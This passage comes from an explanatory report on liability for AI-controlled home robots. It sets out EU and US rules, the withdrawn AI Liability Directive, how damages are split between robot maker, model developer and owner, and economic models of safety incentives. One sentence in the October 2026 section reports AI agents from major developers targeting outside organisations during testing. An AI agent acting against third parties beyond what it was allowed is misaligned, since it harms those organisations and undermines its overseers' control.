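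Article 3 might still not have helped the neighbour get the evidence she needs most. It covered only high-risk systems as the AI Act defines them, and the model that chose the path behind her chair probably would not have qualified. She also couldn't have used Article 3 against the owner, because the AI Act's definition of a user excludes people who use AI privately.

Article 4 would have made courts presume a causal link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output, which for a robot means the movement it produced. The claimant first had to meet three conditions:

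- She had to prove that the defendant had breached a duty of care directly intended to prevent this kind of harm, unless the court already presumed a breach under Article 3.
- It had to be reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the output.
- She had to prove that the output had caused her injury.

If the AI system was not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court found the causal link excessively difficult to prove. The defendant could have rebutted the presumption, for instance by showing that their fault could not have caused the harm.

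### The neighbour's claim against the owner

The proposal would have made little difference in France, where the owner is normally liable as the robot's custodian even if not at fault, because it would have let countries keep rules more favourable to claimants. It would have mattered more in Germany, where the neighbour has to prove that the owner was negligent.

Suppose a German court accepts that telling the robot to hurry with a boiling pot was careless, but the owner argues that the robot would have taken the same path at the same speed without the word "quickly". Under existing law, the neighbour has to prove otherwise, perhaps with logs and tests that only the robot maker can provide. Under the presumption in the withdrawn rules, the owner would have had to prove that the word made no difference.

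But Article 4(6) largely exempted private users from the presumption. It applied to them only if they had "materially interfered with the conditions of the operation", or had been required and able to set those conditions and had failed to do so. According to the recitals, ignoring the instructions when "setting performance conditions" could trigger the presumption, but simply starting an AI system for its intended purpose would not.

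The neighbour could argue that "quickly" set a performance condition. The owner would say it was an ordinary order to a robot designed to take orders, and that seems the better argument. The neighbour's case would be much stronger if the manual had told owners not to hurry the robot when it carried hot liquids near people. The owner would then have ignored an instruction meant to prevent burns, and the breach could easily have affected the robot's speed.

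The table shows who would have had to prove each point if the robot was not high-risk:

| Point in dispute | German law now | Commission's 2022 proposal | Parliament's 2020 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| The neighbour's injury and losses | Neighbour | Neighbour | Neighbour |
| Whether the owner was careless | Neighbour | Neighbour | Owner must prove they were careful |
| Whether the carelessness affected the robot's movement | Neighbour | Owner must disprove it, but only if the presumption applies | Owner, as part of the same defence |
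| Whether the robot's movement caused the burn | Neighbour | Neighbour | Neighbour |

If the owner had given the careful instruction and had no reason to distrust the robot, the 2022 proposal would not have helped the injured bystander, because there would have been no fault for the court to connect to the robot's movement.

The proposal would have done more for someone injured at a business. Suppose a care home lets a robot carry soup through a crowded dining room with nobody watching, although the manual requires supervision, and the robot scalds a visitor. The exemption for private users would not have applied. If the visitor proved the lack of supervision and met the other conditions, the care home would have had to show that supervision would have made no difference.

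### Why the Commission withdrew the proposal

Parliament suspended work on the proposal until the EU had adopted the AI Act, and the Commission sent an updated version in July 2024. That September, Parliament's research service recommended extending the directive to general-purpose AI and eventually to software in general, Stieffatre reported in *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability*. The service also asked the Commission to take account of Parliament's 2020 call for strict liability.

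The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" (Simmons & Simmons, *AI Liability Directive*). Sasdelli, in *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, also mentions calls for simpler digital regulation. Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, opposed the withdrawal in *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks* (2025). He reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, argued that more liability rules could discourage innovation and investment.

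The European Parliament was divided too. Its page tracking the proposal, *AI liability directive*, records that the consumer protection committee called the directive premature and unnecessary in May 2025. The withdrawal became official that October.

Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* reports that a Liberal MEP said stakeholders knew of no case that existing law failed to cover. Existing law does cover the neighbour's case in the sense that she can sue a careless owner in every member state, but that right is of little use if she can't prove how the owner's carelessness affected the robot.

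Axel Voss, the centre-right MEP in charge of the proposal in Parliament, told Euronews (2025) that withdrawing it would leave companies with a patchwork of 27 national legal systems. The proposal would have removed only some of the differences between those systems, because each country would have kept its own definition of fault and rules on damages.

### Bertolini's case for one strictly liable operator

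In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for Parliament's legal affairs committee, law professor Bertolini (2025) argued that the proposal was worse than having no directive. Of the four options he compared, his first choice was strict liability for high-risk AI systems, and his second was a rewritten directive with a clear fault-based rule for those systems. He rejected both withdrawal and the unchanged proposal, but considered the unchanged proposal "even more problematic" because it could also block better legislation later.

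Bertolini's main objection was that claimants would have to prove the hardest part of their case before the presumption could help them. In his example, a car leaves the road and hits a parked vehicle. The driver could switch the automated driving on or off, so the injured person might first have to prove whether the driver or the system caused the crash. He also thought the proposal's idea of fault would clash with national law, for example on medical negligence, and that claimants would often choose more favourable national rules instead.

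Under his alternative, the injured person would sue a single operator who controls the AI system and benefits economically from it. The operator could buy insurance, include the cost in its prices and recover money from other companies that were responsible. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, notes that his plan has no cap on compensation and no development risk defence. Force majeure would remain a defence, and reckless behaviour by the injured person might also be one.

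For an accident in a home, the single operator would probably be the robot maker, because Bertolini suggests that the law could use the AI Act's categories of provider and deployer (the Act's current term for a user), and a private owner is neither. The neighbour would be paid even if the robot was moving carefully and spilled the water only because a child ran into its legs. Under the Product Liability Directive, the maker would probably owe her nothing in that case. But Bertolini's rule would help her only if the robot counted as high-risk, so the dispute could shift from whether the robot was defective to whether it was high-risk.

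He objects that under the 2022 proposal, only a breach of a duty specific to AI could trigger the presumption, which would exclude ordinary carelessness. But the proposal's recitals also include duties that apply whether or not somebody uses AI, and national rules based on how a reasonable person should act. His reading fits claims against providers of high-risk systems better, since Article 4(2) limited those to breaches of listed AI Act requirements.

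The problem with the car is also less serious in the test case, because nobody was steering the robot and the neighbour can easily show that its movement spilled the water. She would have difficulty proving why it moved that way, and the presumption was meant to help with that. Bertolini's objection would be much stronger if a remote operator might have been in control.

In 2022, the Commission had already warned against strict liability, saying that exposing companies and users to greater liability could hamper innovation. Bertolini responds that efficient liability rules cost companies money only after someone has been harmed, and that differing national rules are expensive too. The Brussels think tank CEPS also favours a regulation over a directive in *An AI Liability Regulation would complete the EU’s AI strategy* (2025).

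### The argument returns in October 2026

Security incidents involving AI agents revived the dispute in 2026. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that the Commission was looking into cases where OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had targeted outside organisations during testing. Virkkunen maintained that the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks.

Socialist and Green MEPs demanded new liability rules in a plenary debate on 22 October. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake", according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, pointed out that manufacturers are held liable when a phone charger explodes, and wanted AI companies treated the same way. The new Product Liability Directive already does most of this for robots. She also demanded rules on testing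 and development, which would go further than the directive because a company may cause harm before it has put any product on the market.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP, replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook. That does not answer the complaint about compensation. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the Act, argues that its fines can punish a company without paying the victim (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). The centre-right was also divided, with Voss calling for an international inspection system that would include liability requirements.

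Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, blamed national governments for the proposal's failure. He said there had been "a big reluctance by the Council", where those governments vote, and that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already covered some aspects of liability. A new proposal would need the same governments' support.

Renew Europe's *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026) describes a seminar on chatbots that the liberal group in Parliament held in November. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have proposed a replacement for the withdrawn rules. The new Product Liability Directive took a little over four years from proposal to application. At that pace, rules proposed in early 2027 would not help anyone injured before about 2031.

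## How is the bill shared between the robot maker, the developer of its AI model and the user?

Suppose the robot that scalded the neighbour runs on an AI model that another company trained. She can sue the robot maker for its own mistakes and the model's. But if the robot maker is a start-up with little money and the model developer is a large technology company, she would also want to sue the developer. A court would have to decide whether the developer is liable at all before it could divide the damages.

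### American law protects suppliers of sound parts

Under section 5 of the Restatement on products liability, a company that supplies a part is liable for harm done by the finished product if the part itself was defective and the defect caused the harm. The supplier is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm. A supplier that sold a sound part and had no role in the product's design is not liable, even if the buyer built something dangerous with it. Siemens relied on this kind of protection when Thomas Jones sued over his head injury.

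Another factory accident shows how the rule works. McArthur Davis lost three fingers and half a thumb in 1996 at a Sharp microwave-oven plant in Memphis, when a colleague restarted a production line while Davis was clearing scrap from a metal press. Komatsu made the press, which had a light curtain, an infrared beam that stops the line when anything breaks it. But a robot that unloaded the press stood in the beam, so the line could run only with the curtain switched off. Orii, which had drawn up the line's layout, settled. Davis's expert criticised the line but said he was not criticising the press as a stand-alone machine.

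A federal trial court ruled for Komatsu, and an appeals court then asked the Supreme Court of Tennessee whether the state recognised the component-part rule. The court adopted section 5 in *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), mainly because suppliers would otherwise have to hire experts to check their customers' designs. It noted that every court to consider such a rule had accepted it. California's standard jury instructions also include the rule, according to Justia's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*.

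That reason is weaker for a company that sells a model specifically to control robots, since it knows roughly what its customers are building. But it may not know how strong the robot's arms are, what the safety layer does, or whether anyone will ask the robot to carry boiling water. Suppose the model could stop the robot whenever a person came near, and the robot maker switched this function off because the robot kept freezing in busy kitchens. The developer would have much the same defence as Komatsu.

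To show that the model itself was defective, the neighbour's expert could run the same version on other robots. If they all pass close behind seated people when told to hurry, the fault is probably in the model. If only this robot does so, the robot maker's settings are a more likely cause.

The neighbour could also argue that the developer helped design the robot. According to the Restatement's commentary, a supplier takes a substantial part in the design if, for example, it designs a component specifically for the product or helps change the product to accept the component. Building a component to the buyer's specifications or giving technical advice is not enough.

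The closest ruling on AI came in 2025 from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the chatbot case that settled in January 2026. The mother had also sued Google, which had not released the app. The judge ruled that Google would not have supplied a component if the app's developers had merely used technology Google had made public. But the judge let the claim against Google continue because the mother also alleged that it had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and provided computing power that the app could not run without.

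The judge contrasted this with an earlier case in which a supplier had designed car seats with Saturn but had not taken a substantial part in integrating them into the cars. The mother could also pursue Google for aiding and abetting, but she would have had to prove that Google actually knew the app was defective and gave substantial help. At that stage, the court had to assume that her allegations were true, so the ruling suggests which facts could make a model developer liable but did not find Google liable.

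### European law makes the developer prove its defence

Under article 8(1)(b) of the European Union's Product Liability Directive, the manufacturer of a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer of the product if the component made the product defective and the product's manufacturer integrated it or agreed to its integration. Recital 13, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* (2024), treats AI providers as manufacturers, so a developer that runs its model remotely can't avoid the directive by calling the model a service.

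The developer has a defence under article 11(1)(f) if it proves that the robot's defect is due to the robot's design or to instructions the robot maker gave the developer. This would cover the case where the robot maker switched off the stopping function. The outcome is less clear if the model chose a path too close to the chair and the robot maker had set no minimum distance. The developer would probably have to show that the robot's design alone explains the defect, because otherwise both companies contributed to it.

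The American and European rules reach similar results when the evidence is clear, but the European rule favours the neighbour when it isn't. Under the European rule, she must first show that the model was defective, and the directive's presumptions help her do so, but the developer then has to prove that the robot's design was to blame. In the United States, she would have to prove either that the model was defective or that the developer took a substantial part in the design.

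### Bought, tuned together or downloaded

A robot maker may pay another company for access to a general-purpose AI model. The robot sends images and instructions to the developer's computers and receives a plan in return. The developer does not design the robot and may know little about it, so an American court would probably hold the developer liable only if the model itself was defective.

Alternatively, the two companies might tune the model together. If the developer's engineers collected training data on this particular robot, helped decide how fast it should walk and tested it in kitchens, the developer probably played a substantial part in designing it. The developer might cite the car seats, but unlike a seat, the model helps control where the machine goes. In Europe, the developer would struggle to blame a design that its own engineers had helped create.

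The robot maker could also download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the numbers produced by training so that anyone can run it. Under the reasoning in the chatbot case, publishing a model may not count as supplying a component. An injured American might still sue the developer for negligence, but would have to persuade a court that the developer owed a duty to people near robots it did not know about.

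The EU directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that posts a robot model online would normally be exempt, because under the recitals, putting such software in an open repository does not by itself count as supplying it on the market. However, the directive does cover products that a business supplies free of charge in the course of a commercial activity. If a company gave away a robot model to sell the chips that run it, a court might well find that it was acting commercially.

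An open-weight model is not always open source. The recitals describe open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone may freely use, change and pass on, so a model whose licence bans commercial use would not fit that description.

If the exemption applies, the neighbour can still sue the robot maker, so losing the developer as a defendant matters mainly if the robot maker can't pay.

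| How the robot maker got the model | Developer's position in the United States | Developer's position in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Through a paid interface | Liable if the model was defective in itself | Liable if the model was defective, unless it proves the robot's design was to blame |
| Tuned jointly with the developer | Probably also liable if the integration made the robot defective | Liable if the model was defective, with a much weaker defence |
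| Downloaded free, from a university | Probably not liable | Normally exempt |
| Downloaded free, from a company that profits from its use | Probably not liable, but untested | Possibly liable, depending on whether the supply was commercial |

### What Google tells robot makers

Model developers also try to limit their liability by contract. Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), customers using models that can control robots accept that Google has not tested the models with every robot and gives no warranty of safety, and that they operate their hardware "completely at your own risk". Google also warns that the models may behave unpredictably and asks customers to use discretion before running them in commercial or public settings.

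The clause also bans safety-critical uses, including healthcare, transportation, and other areas where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Carrying boiling water past a dinner guest arguably falls in the last category. The terms also forbid using the service in products that people under 18 are likely to access, which would be a problem for a robot in a family home.

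Google's promotional *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the model stops a humanoid when a person is nearby and restarts it once the area is clear. But the model's documentation (Google DeepMind, 2026) repeats the ban on safety-critical uses, and Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* adds that the ability to detect people is not a guaranteed safety-rated system. A robot maker that relied on this ability as its only safety layer would be ignoring that warning.

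These terms can't take away the neighbour's claim, because she never agreed to them. Google could still use them in court as evidence that it warned the robot maker and that the robot maker chose to use the model in a kitchen anyway. She could answer that a company which advertises a model's behaviour around people should expect customers to use it around people.

Contracts matter more when the companies divide the bill between themselves. A contractual indemnity is a promise to cover another company's losses, such as damages it must pay an injured person. The robot clause contains no such promise to Google, but the terms incorporate Google's general API terms, so a robot maker would also have to check those for an indemnity.

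Gabison and Xian explain that an AI developer might insist on an indemnity because it can't predict how its customers will use the model, and so can't estimate the risk. They think contracts between the companies are a good way to divide that risk, but only after courts and legislators have made clear who is liable without a contract. A robot maker can't sensibly price an indemnity if nobody knows whether the developer would be liable without it.

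### Dividing 300,000

Suppose the neighbour wins her full $300,000, and the jury assigns 50% of the responsibility to the robot maker, 30% to the model developer and 20% to the owner. Their shares are then $150,000, $90,000 and $60,000.

Under joint and several liability, she can collect the whole $300,000 from any of them, but only once. She would probably choose the robot maker. It could then seek contribution, which is repayment from the others of what it paid beyond its own share. The developer would owe it $90,000 and the owner $60,000. If both can pay, the robot maker bears only the $150,000 share the jury assigned it.

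Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. If the developer is insolvent, the neighbour gets $150,000 from the robot maker and $60,000 from the owner, which leaves her $90,000 short. Joint liability would put that loss on the other defendants. Several liability also gives the robot maker a strong reason to blame the other two, because it saves $3,000 for each percentage point of fault that shifts to them.

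Supporters of joint liability argue that an innocent victim should not lose money because one wrongdoer cannot pay. Opponents object that a company responsible for a small part of an accident may have to pay for all of it. If the neighbour's host were uninsured and the robot maker bankrupt, the developer would pay the full $300,000 despite being 30% responsible.

Many American states compromise, some by making a defendant jointly liable only above a certain share of the fault. In Texas the share must be more than 50%, so the robot maker would owe $150,000 at exactly 50%, but could have to pay the full $300,000 at 51%. Pennsylvania's threshold is 60%. Nguyen and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), in which the jury put 45% of the fault on an employer and 19% on its employee. The court added the two shares, which took the employer over the threshold. The same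 could happen to a robot company if a jury gave separate shares to the company and its remote operator.

Other states redistribute what an insolvent defendant can't pay. Nguyen and colleagues found that modern American courts and statutes usually do this in proportion to the remaining shares. The robot maker, with a 50% share, would pay about $64,300 of the missing $90,000, and the owner, with a 20% share, would pay about $25,700.

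Several liability may also harm the neighbour less than it appears from these numbers, because a robot maker can be liable for all the harm a defective component causes. A California appeals court took this approach, which not every state follows, in *Wimberly v. Derby Cycle Corp.* (1997), a case about a bicycle with a defective fork. California normally makes defendants pay only their own share of damages for pain, but the court refused to let the bicycle company reduce its liability by blaming the fork's maker. If a court treated the robot's AI model like the fork, the robot maker would owe the developer's $90,000 as well as its own $150,000.

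Legislators have said little about how AI companies should split liability. Colorado passed a law in May 2026 that divides fault between AI developers and the businesses that deploy their systems, but it covers discrimination, not physical injuries.

### The European version, with a discount for small software firms

Under Article 12(1) of the EU directive, companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. If the robot and its model were both defective, the neighbour could claim the full 300,000 euros from either company. The owner is not one of these companies, and the owner's carelessness does not reduce what the neighbour can claim from them.

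After paying her, the robot maker could seek repayment from the developer under article 14. National law determines each company's final share and whether the robot maker can recover anything from the owner. If a court used the same percentages, the robot maker would recover 90,000 euros from the developer and 60,000 euros from a careless owner.

Article 12(2) lets a small software firm avoid that repayment on two conditions. First, the firm must have been a micro or small enterprise when it put the software on the market, which under EU rules means fewer than 50 staff and annual turnover or a balance sheet of no more than 10 million euros. Linked and partner companies count towards these limits, so a large technology company can't qualify by putting its robot model in a small subsidiary. Second, the robot maker must have waived its right of recourse in the contract. The robot maker would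 then recover only the owner's 60,000 and bear the remaining 240,000 itself.

The recitals justify this as support for innovation by small software companies. It does not affect the injured person's claim, because the firm remains fully liable to her. But if she sues the small firm first and collects all 300,000 euros, the waiver may not protect it. The firm could ask the robot maker to contribute the maker's share, but would need an indemnity to recover its own 90,000 euro share. A small developer should therefore ask for an indemnity as well as a waiver.

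The table shows who bears the loss in the end, with amounts in dollars or euros and rounded to the nearest hundred:

| Situation | Robot maker | Model developer | Owner | Neighbour's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can pay and no contract changes the shares | 150,000 | 90,000 | 60,000 | 0 |
| Developer insolvent, several liability | 150,000 | 0 | 60,000 | 90,000 |
| Developer insolvent, joint liability, robot maker absorbs the gap | 240,000 | 0 | 60,000 | 0 |
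| Developer insolvent, remaining defendants share the gap | 214,300 | 0 | 85,700 | 0 |
| Robot maker has waived recourse against a small EU developer | 240,000 | 0 | 60,000 | 0 |
| Robot maker has promised to indemnify the developer | 240,000 | 0 | 60,000 | 0 |

The last four rows assume that the owner, or the owner's insurer, can pay. If not, the robot maker could bear the full 300,000.

### How jurors might choose the percentages

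American juries have wide freedom to set these percentages, and a November 2026 mock-juror experiment by Nguyen and colleagues suggests they may be lenient toward the company behind an AI system. Each of the 199 participants judged two of four cases: a fake kidnapping using a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data.

The AI itself was blamed in 97 answers. When the researchers ruled out that option, the user alone was given more of the fault in 31 of those answers, the victim alone in 23, and both in 17.

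How the AI's share of fault is reassigned can make a large difference to what the company owes. In the manuscript case, three participants each assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One then moved the AI's entire share to the company, another divided it among the other parties in proportion to their existing shares, and the third raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45% and lowered the company's to 30%. With $300,000 in damages and several liability, the company would owe $165,000, about $141,000 or $90,000, respectively.

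In the last stage, participants saw a calculator that showed what their percentages would mean in money. Some also learned about a rule with a sharp threshold, such as one that makes a company pay everything once its share reaches 51%. Only 10 of 258 answers from this group moved a share across the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 from participants who had not heard of such a rule. Those who crossed it generally didn't mention the money. One participant made what they called "a small adjustment" to a victim's fault, from 50% to 49%, which was just enough to preserve the victim's compensation.

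These results are only a rough guide to a robot trial. The participants all had university degrees, worked online and decided alone, while real jurors have more varied backgrounds and argue with each other. The participants also read a short description instead of hearing weeks of expert evidence. The researchers designed two of the cases so that the company had not contributed to the harm, which makes it less surprising that some participants blamed others. Several of the victims had also been careless, for example by ignoring emails about backups.

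The study also tested ordinary carelessness, whereas a jury in a product liability case would decide whether the robot was defective. In such a case, jurors who think "the robot did it" might find it natural to hold the robot maker responsible. The study doesn't show how a jury would divide fault between a robot maker and a model developer, because it treated the company behind the AI as a single party. Nguyen and colleagues expect such companies to settle that split by contract or negotiation.

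One proposal would make companies and users who carelessly deploy or use generative AI jointly and severally liable. Its proponents accept that this could burden small developers and would not help when jurors shift blame to the victim. If jurors instead shifted blame from the robot maker to an uninsured owner, the proposal would let an injured neighbour collect the owner's share from the robot maker, provided the jurors also found the maker careless.

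## How does liability change what a developer spends on safety?

Liability can compensate the neighbour for the burn. It can also make future burns less likely, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Economists have a standard model of how much such a company should spend on prevention. To keep the calculation simple, suppose the developer builds both the robot and its AI model, as 1X does.

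### The cheapest total

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the sum of two costs, the harm that accidents do and the expense of avoiding them. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economics, writes that sum as:

x + p(x)h

Here x is spending on precautions, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h is the harm an accident causes. For a whole fleet, p(x) can stand for the expected number of accidents a year. Companies usually start with the most effective precautions, so eventually the next precaution costs more than the harm it would prevent.

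Take a fleet whose robots injure 20 bystanders a year, at an average cost of 400,000 dollars or euros each. (All the figures for this fleet are invented.) Measure A, software that slows the robots and steers them round seated people, costs 3 million a year and cuts the accidents to 8. Measure B, a set of extra sensors, costs another 3 million and cuts them to 5. The table gives the results in millions a year:

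| Choice | Precautions | Accidents | Harm | Total cost | Developer pays under strict liability | Developer pays under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 20 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| A | 3.0 | 8 | 3.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 3.0 |
| A and B | 6.0 | 5 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |

A alone has the lowest total cost. Adding B would cost 3 million and prevent three more injuries, which amount to 1.2 million in harm. That figure counts 400,000 per injury, which already includes the victim's pain. Some people will still object that a company should never accept an injury it could have prevented, but no useful kitchen robot is free of risk.

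American courts have a similar test for negligence, which Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A defendant is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the injury multiplied by the size of the loss. Measure A prevents 4.8 million of harm for 3 million, so leaving it out is negligent, but leaving out B is not. A court has to test the measures one at a time, because together they cost 6 million and prevent 6 million of harm, which would make B look borderline.

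Strict liability and negligence both lead the developer to adopt A. Under strict liability, it pays for the precautions and for every injury, so it picks the option with the lowest total cost. Under negligence, adopting A frees it from liability, so it pays 3.0 million instead of 8.0 million and has no reason to add B.

### Why negligence allows too many robots

Eight accidents a year still happen after the developer adopts A. Under strict liability the developer pays the resulting 3.2 million, but under negligence the injured bystanders bear it. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed that the choice of liability rule changes how much of a risky activity goes on, which economists call the activity level. In one of his examples, a careful taxi driver owes injured pedestrians nothing under negligence, so fares don't reflect their injuries and people take too many taxis.

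Suppose that in a fleet of 10,000 robots with measure A, each robot causes an average of $320 of harm a year. The developer would add about $27 a month to the rent under strict liability, but not under negligence. For comparison, 1X charges $499 a month for NEO. Under negligence, someone who would be only $200 a year better off renting a robot would therefore rent one, even though it would cause other people an expected $320 of harm a year.

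American product liability has much the same weakness, because its tests for design and warning defects have moved closer to negligence, as *Law Proofing the Future* notes. A maker that adopted A and rejected B would have a good defence to a design claim, so the eight injured bystanders might get nothing. The European test might help some of them, but probably not all.

Courts impose true strict liability on activities such as blasting, but they generally require the activity to be both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues against requiring the activity to be uncommon. Home robots illustrate the problem because, as more households get one, the total harm grows while the activity becomes harder to call uncommon.

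Strict liability could also lead to too few robots. *Liability for Robots* (2021) argues that replacing people with robots would probably cut accident costs dramatically, even if the law did nothing else. Suppose owners who carry their own pots cause 500 in harm a year and pay only when they are careless. A robot that causes 320 is safer, but if strict liability adds that 320 to its price, some owners might keep carrying the pots themselves. No published data yet show whether home robots spill less than people do.

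### Harm that nobody claims

Strict liability leads to A only if the developer expects to pay for nearly all the harm it causes. Often it won't, because a bystander may be unable to prove a defect, or her burn may be too small to justify paying an expert.

If victims claim only 40% of the harm, doing nothing costs the developer 3.2 million, which is 40% of 8.0 million. Adopting A costs 4.28 million, which is 3 million for the measure plus 40% of the remaining 3.2 million in harm. The developer therefore does nothing, and the total cost to everyone is 8.0 million instead of the 6.2 million it would be with A. On these figures, A saves the developer money only if victims claim more than 62.5% of the harm.

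Victims have no reason to correct this, because each one weighs only her own award against her own legal costs, not the accidents her lawsuit might prevent. In an example from Shavell's survey, an accident that is certain to happen without precautions causes 100 in harm, and suing costs 200, so nobody sues. If victims did sue, the injurer would spend 1 on a precaution that cuts the probability to 1%, and the total expected cost, including lawsuits, would fall from 100 to 4.

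Negligence may preserve the incentive to adopt A slightly better. With 40% of the harm claimed, doing nothing still costs the developer 3.2 million, while adopting A costs 3.0 million and ends its liability. But this assumes that a careless developer pays for all 20 accidents. If the court can tell from the robots' logs which 12 accidents A would have prevented, the developer should pay only for those. Doing nothing then has an expected cost of 1.92 million, which is less than the cost of A, so the developer skips A again. If the court has only statistics, each of the 20 victims can argue that A would more likely than not have prevented her accident, because it would have prevented 60% of such accidents.

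Economists usually propose multiplying the damages. If victims claim 40% of the harm, each award should be 2.5 times the loss, so the neighbour would get 750,000 instead of 300,000. The developer's expected costs then return to 8.0, 6.2 and 8.0 million, and it chooses A.

To increase damages enough to make up for harm that developers never pay for, a court would need to know what share of harm leads to payment, which nobody appears to have measured for robots. Punitive damages are the nearest existing tool, but American courts usually reserve them for serious misconduct and most continental European courts do not award them. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the jury's punitive award raised Tesla's total bill to about 5.7 times its share of the compensation. That multiple would be correct only if about 18% of such harm led to payment, but the jury chose the amount to punish Tesla and was not estimating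 how many victims sue.

### Companies that cannot pay

A judgment-proof company lacks the assets or insurance to pay the damages it owes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) explains that someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000, because they can't lose more than they have.

Suppose the developer has 3 million available for claims, and investors fund precautions separately. Under strict liability, doing nothing costs the developer 3.0 million, even though its robots do 8.0 million of harm. Adopting A costs 6.0 million, because the developer pays for the measure and the remaining claims still use up its assets, so it does nothing. It would need more than 6.2 million in assets before A became cheaper. Under negligence, it would need only a little over 3 million, because A would end its liability.

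Shavell concludes that the problem is generally less severe under negligence, but *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2005) shows that negligence can lead to less care than strict liability in more realistic versions of the model. The paper also points out that a legal cap on damages has the same effect as limited assets in the basic model. Michigan's cap, which William Holbrook tried to avoid after his wife's death, could therefore weaken a company's incentive to take care even if the company can pay in full.

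A start-up may have more to lose than the money in its bank account. Investors who value the company at a billion dollars have good reason to keep it out of bankruptcy. They have less reason if the company is already failing or runs its robots through a subsidiary with few assets.

Multiplying damages does not help here, because the developer has only 3 million to pay claims. A multiplier of 2.5 raises damages from 400,000 to 1 million per successful claim, so the 3 million covers three claims in full instead of seven.

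Compulsory liability insurance might work better. Companies with few assets have little reason to buy it voluntarily. If a person with $30,000 in assets insured against a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium would cover losses they could not have paid themselves.

If the insurer can check whether the developer has adopted A, a fair premium is 8.0 million without it and 3.2 million with it. Adopting A then saves the developer 1.8 million after the measure's 3 million cost. If the insurer can't check, the premium is the same either way, so the developer saves 3 million by skipping A. An insurer that expects this will charge 8.0 million. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, also concludes that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they can't.

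Requiring insurance makes the developer pay for expected harm in advance, even if the insurer can't observe how careful the developer is. This raises the price of the robots, so there are fewer of them. But the requirement can also keep out small companies whose robots would have been worth having.

The next table shows what each choice would cost the developer under strict liability, again in millions a year:

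| Situation | Nothing | A | A and B | Developer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays for all harm | 8.0 | 6.2 | 8.0 | A |
| Victims claim 40% of the harm | 3.2 | 4.28 | 6.8 | Nothing |
| Victims claim 40%, damages multiplied by 2.5 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 8.0 | A |
| Developer has 3 million in assets | 3.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 | Nothing |
| Full insurance, insurer can check precautions | 8.0 | 6.2 | 8.0 | A |
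| Full insurance, insurer can't check | 8.0 | 11.0 | 14.0 | Nothing |

### What is different about general-purpose robots

Shavell's survey points out that the negligence standard leaves out precautions that courts can't observe, but a strictly liable company still has a reason to take them. Research can be one of these precautions, because nobody can see the research that a robot developer never did, whereas an inspector could see that General Motors had fitted a gate without an interlock.

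Suppose that spending 1 million on research into how people move around kitchens would prevent four of the eight accidents that remain after A, saving 1.6 million. The developer would do the research under strict liability, but probably not under negligence, because a claimant could hardly prove what the research would have discovered.

*Liability for Robots* calls the accidents such research could prevent "design limitations", which happen when a robot meets a situation its designers did not foresee. A self-driving car, for example, may fail to account for an unusually slippery stretch of road. The paper argues that conventional product liability law can't treat every such gap as a design defect, although more research might produce cars that learn about the road and warn each other. Some gaps are easier to prove as defects than this suggests, because the neighbour's expert can propose that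 the robot slow down near people without listing every room it might enter.

Even under strict liability, developers can have too little incentive to fund some safety research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) finds that AI companies do too little of it partly because it has large upfront costs and competitors benefit from the results. If the kitchen research cost 2 million and a rival could copy it to prevent four accidents of its own, the total saving would be 3.2 million. The developer would save only 1.6 million of that, so it would not pay for the research alone.

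The developer also can't list every task owners will give the robot. A company that makes welding robots can estimate how often they will hit someone, but nobody knows in advance how many owners of a language-instructed robot will ask for boiling water or how close their guests will sit. Under negligence, a court has to estimate those risks to decide which precautions were worthwhile. Under strict liability, it needs to know only that the robot caused the injury and how much harm it did. The developer estimates the risks and decides which precautions are worthwhile, using data from its fleet.

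Uncertainty about what a court will demand can also lead to too much care. Shavell's survey explains that, to avoid being mistakenly found negligent, a company may take more precautions than are worthwhile. A developer might stop its robots from carrying anything hot, even if the robots would spill less than their owners do.

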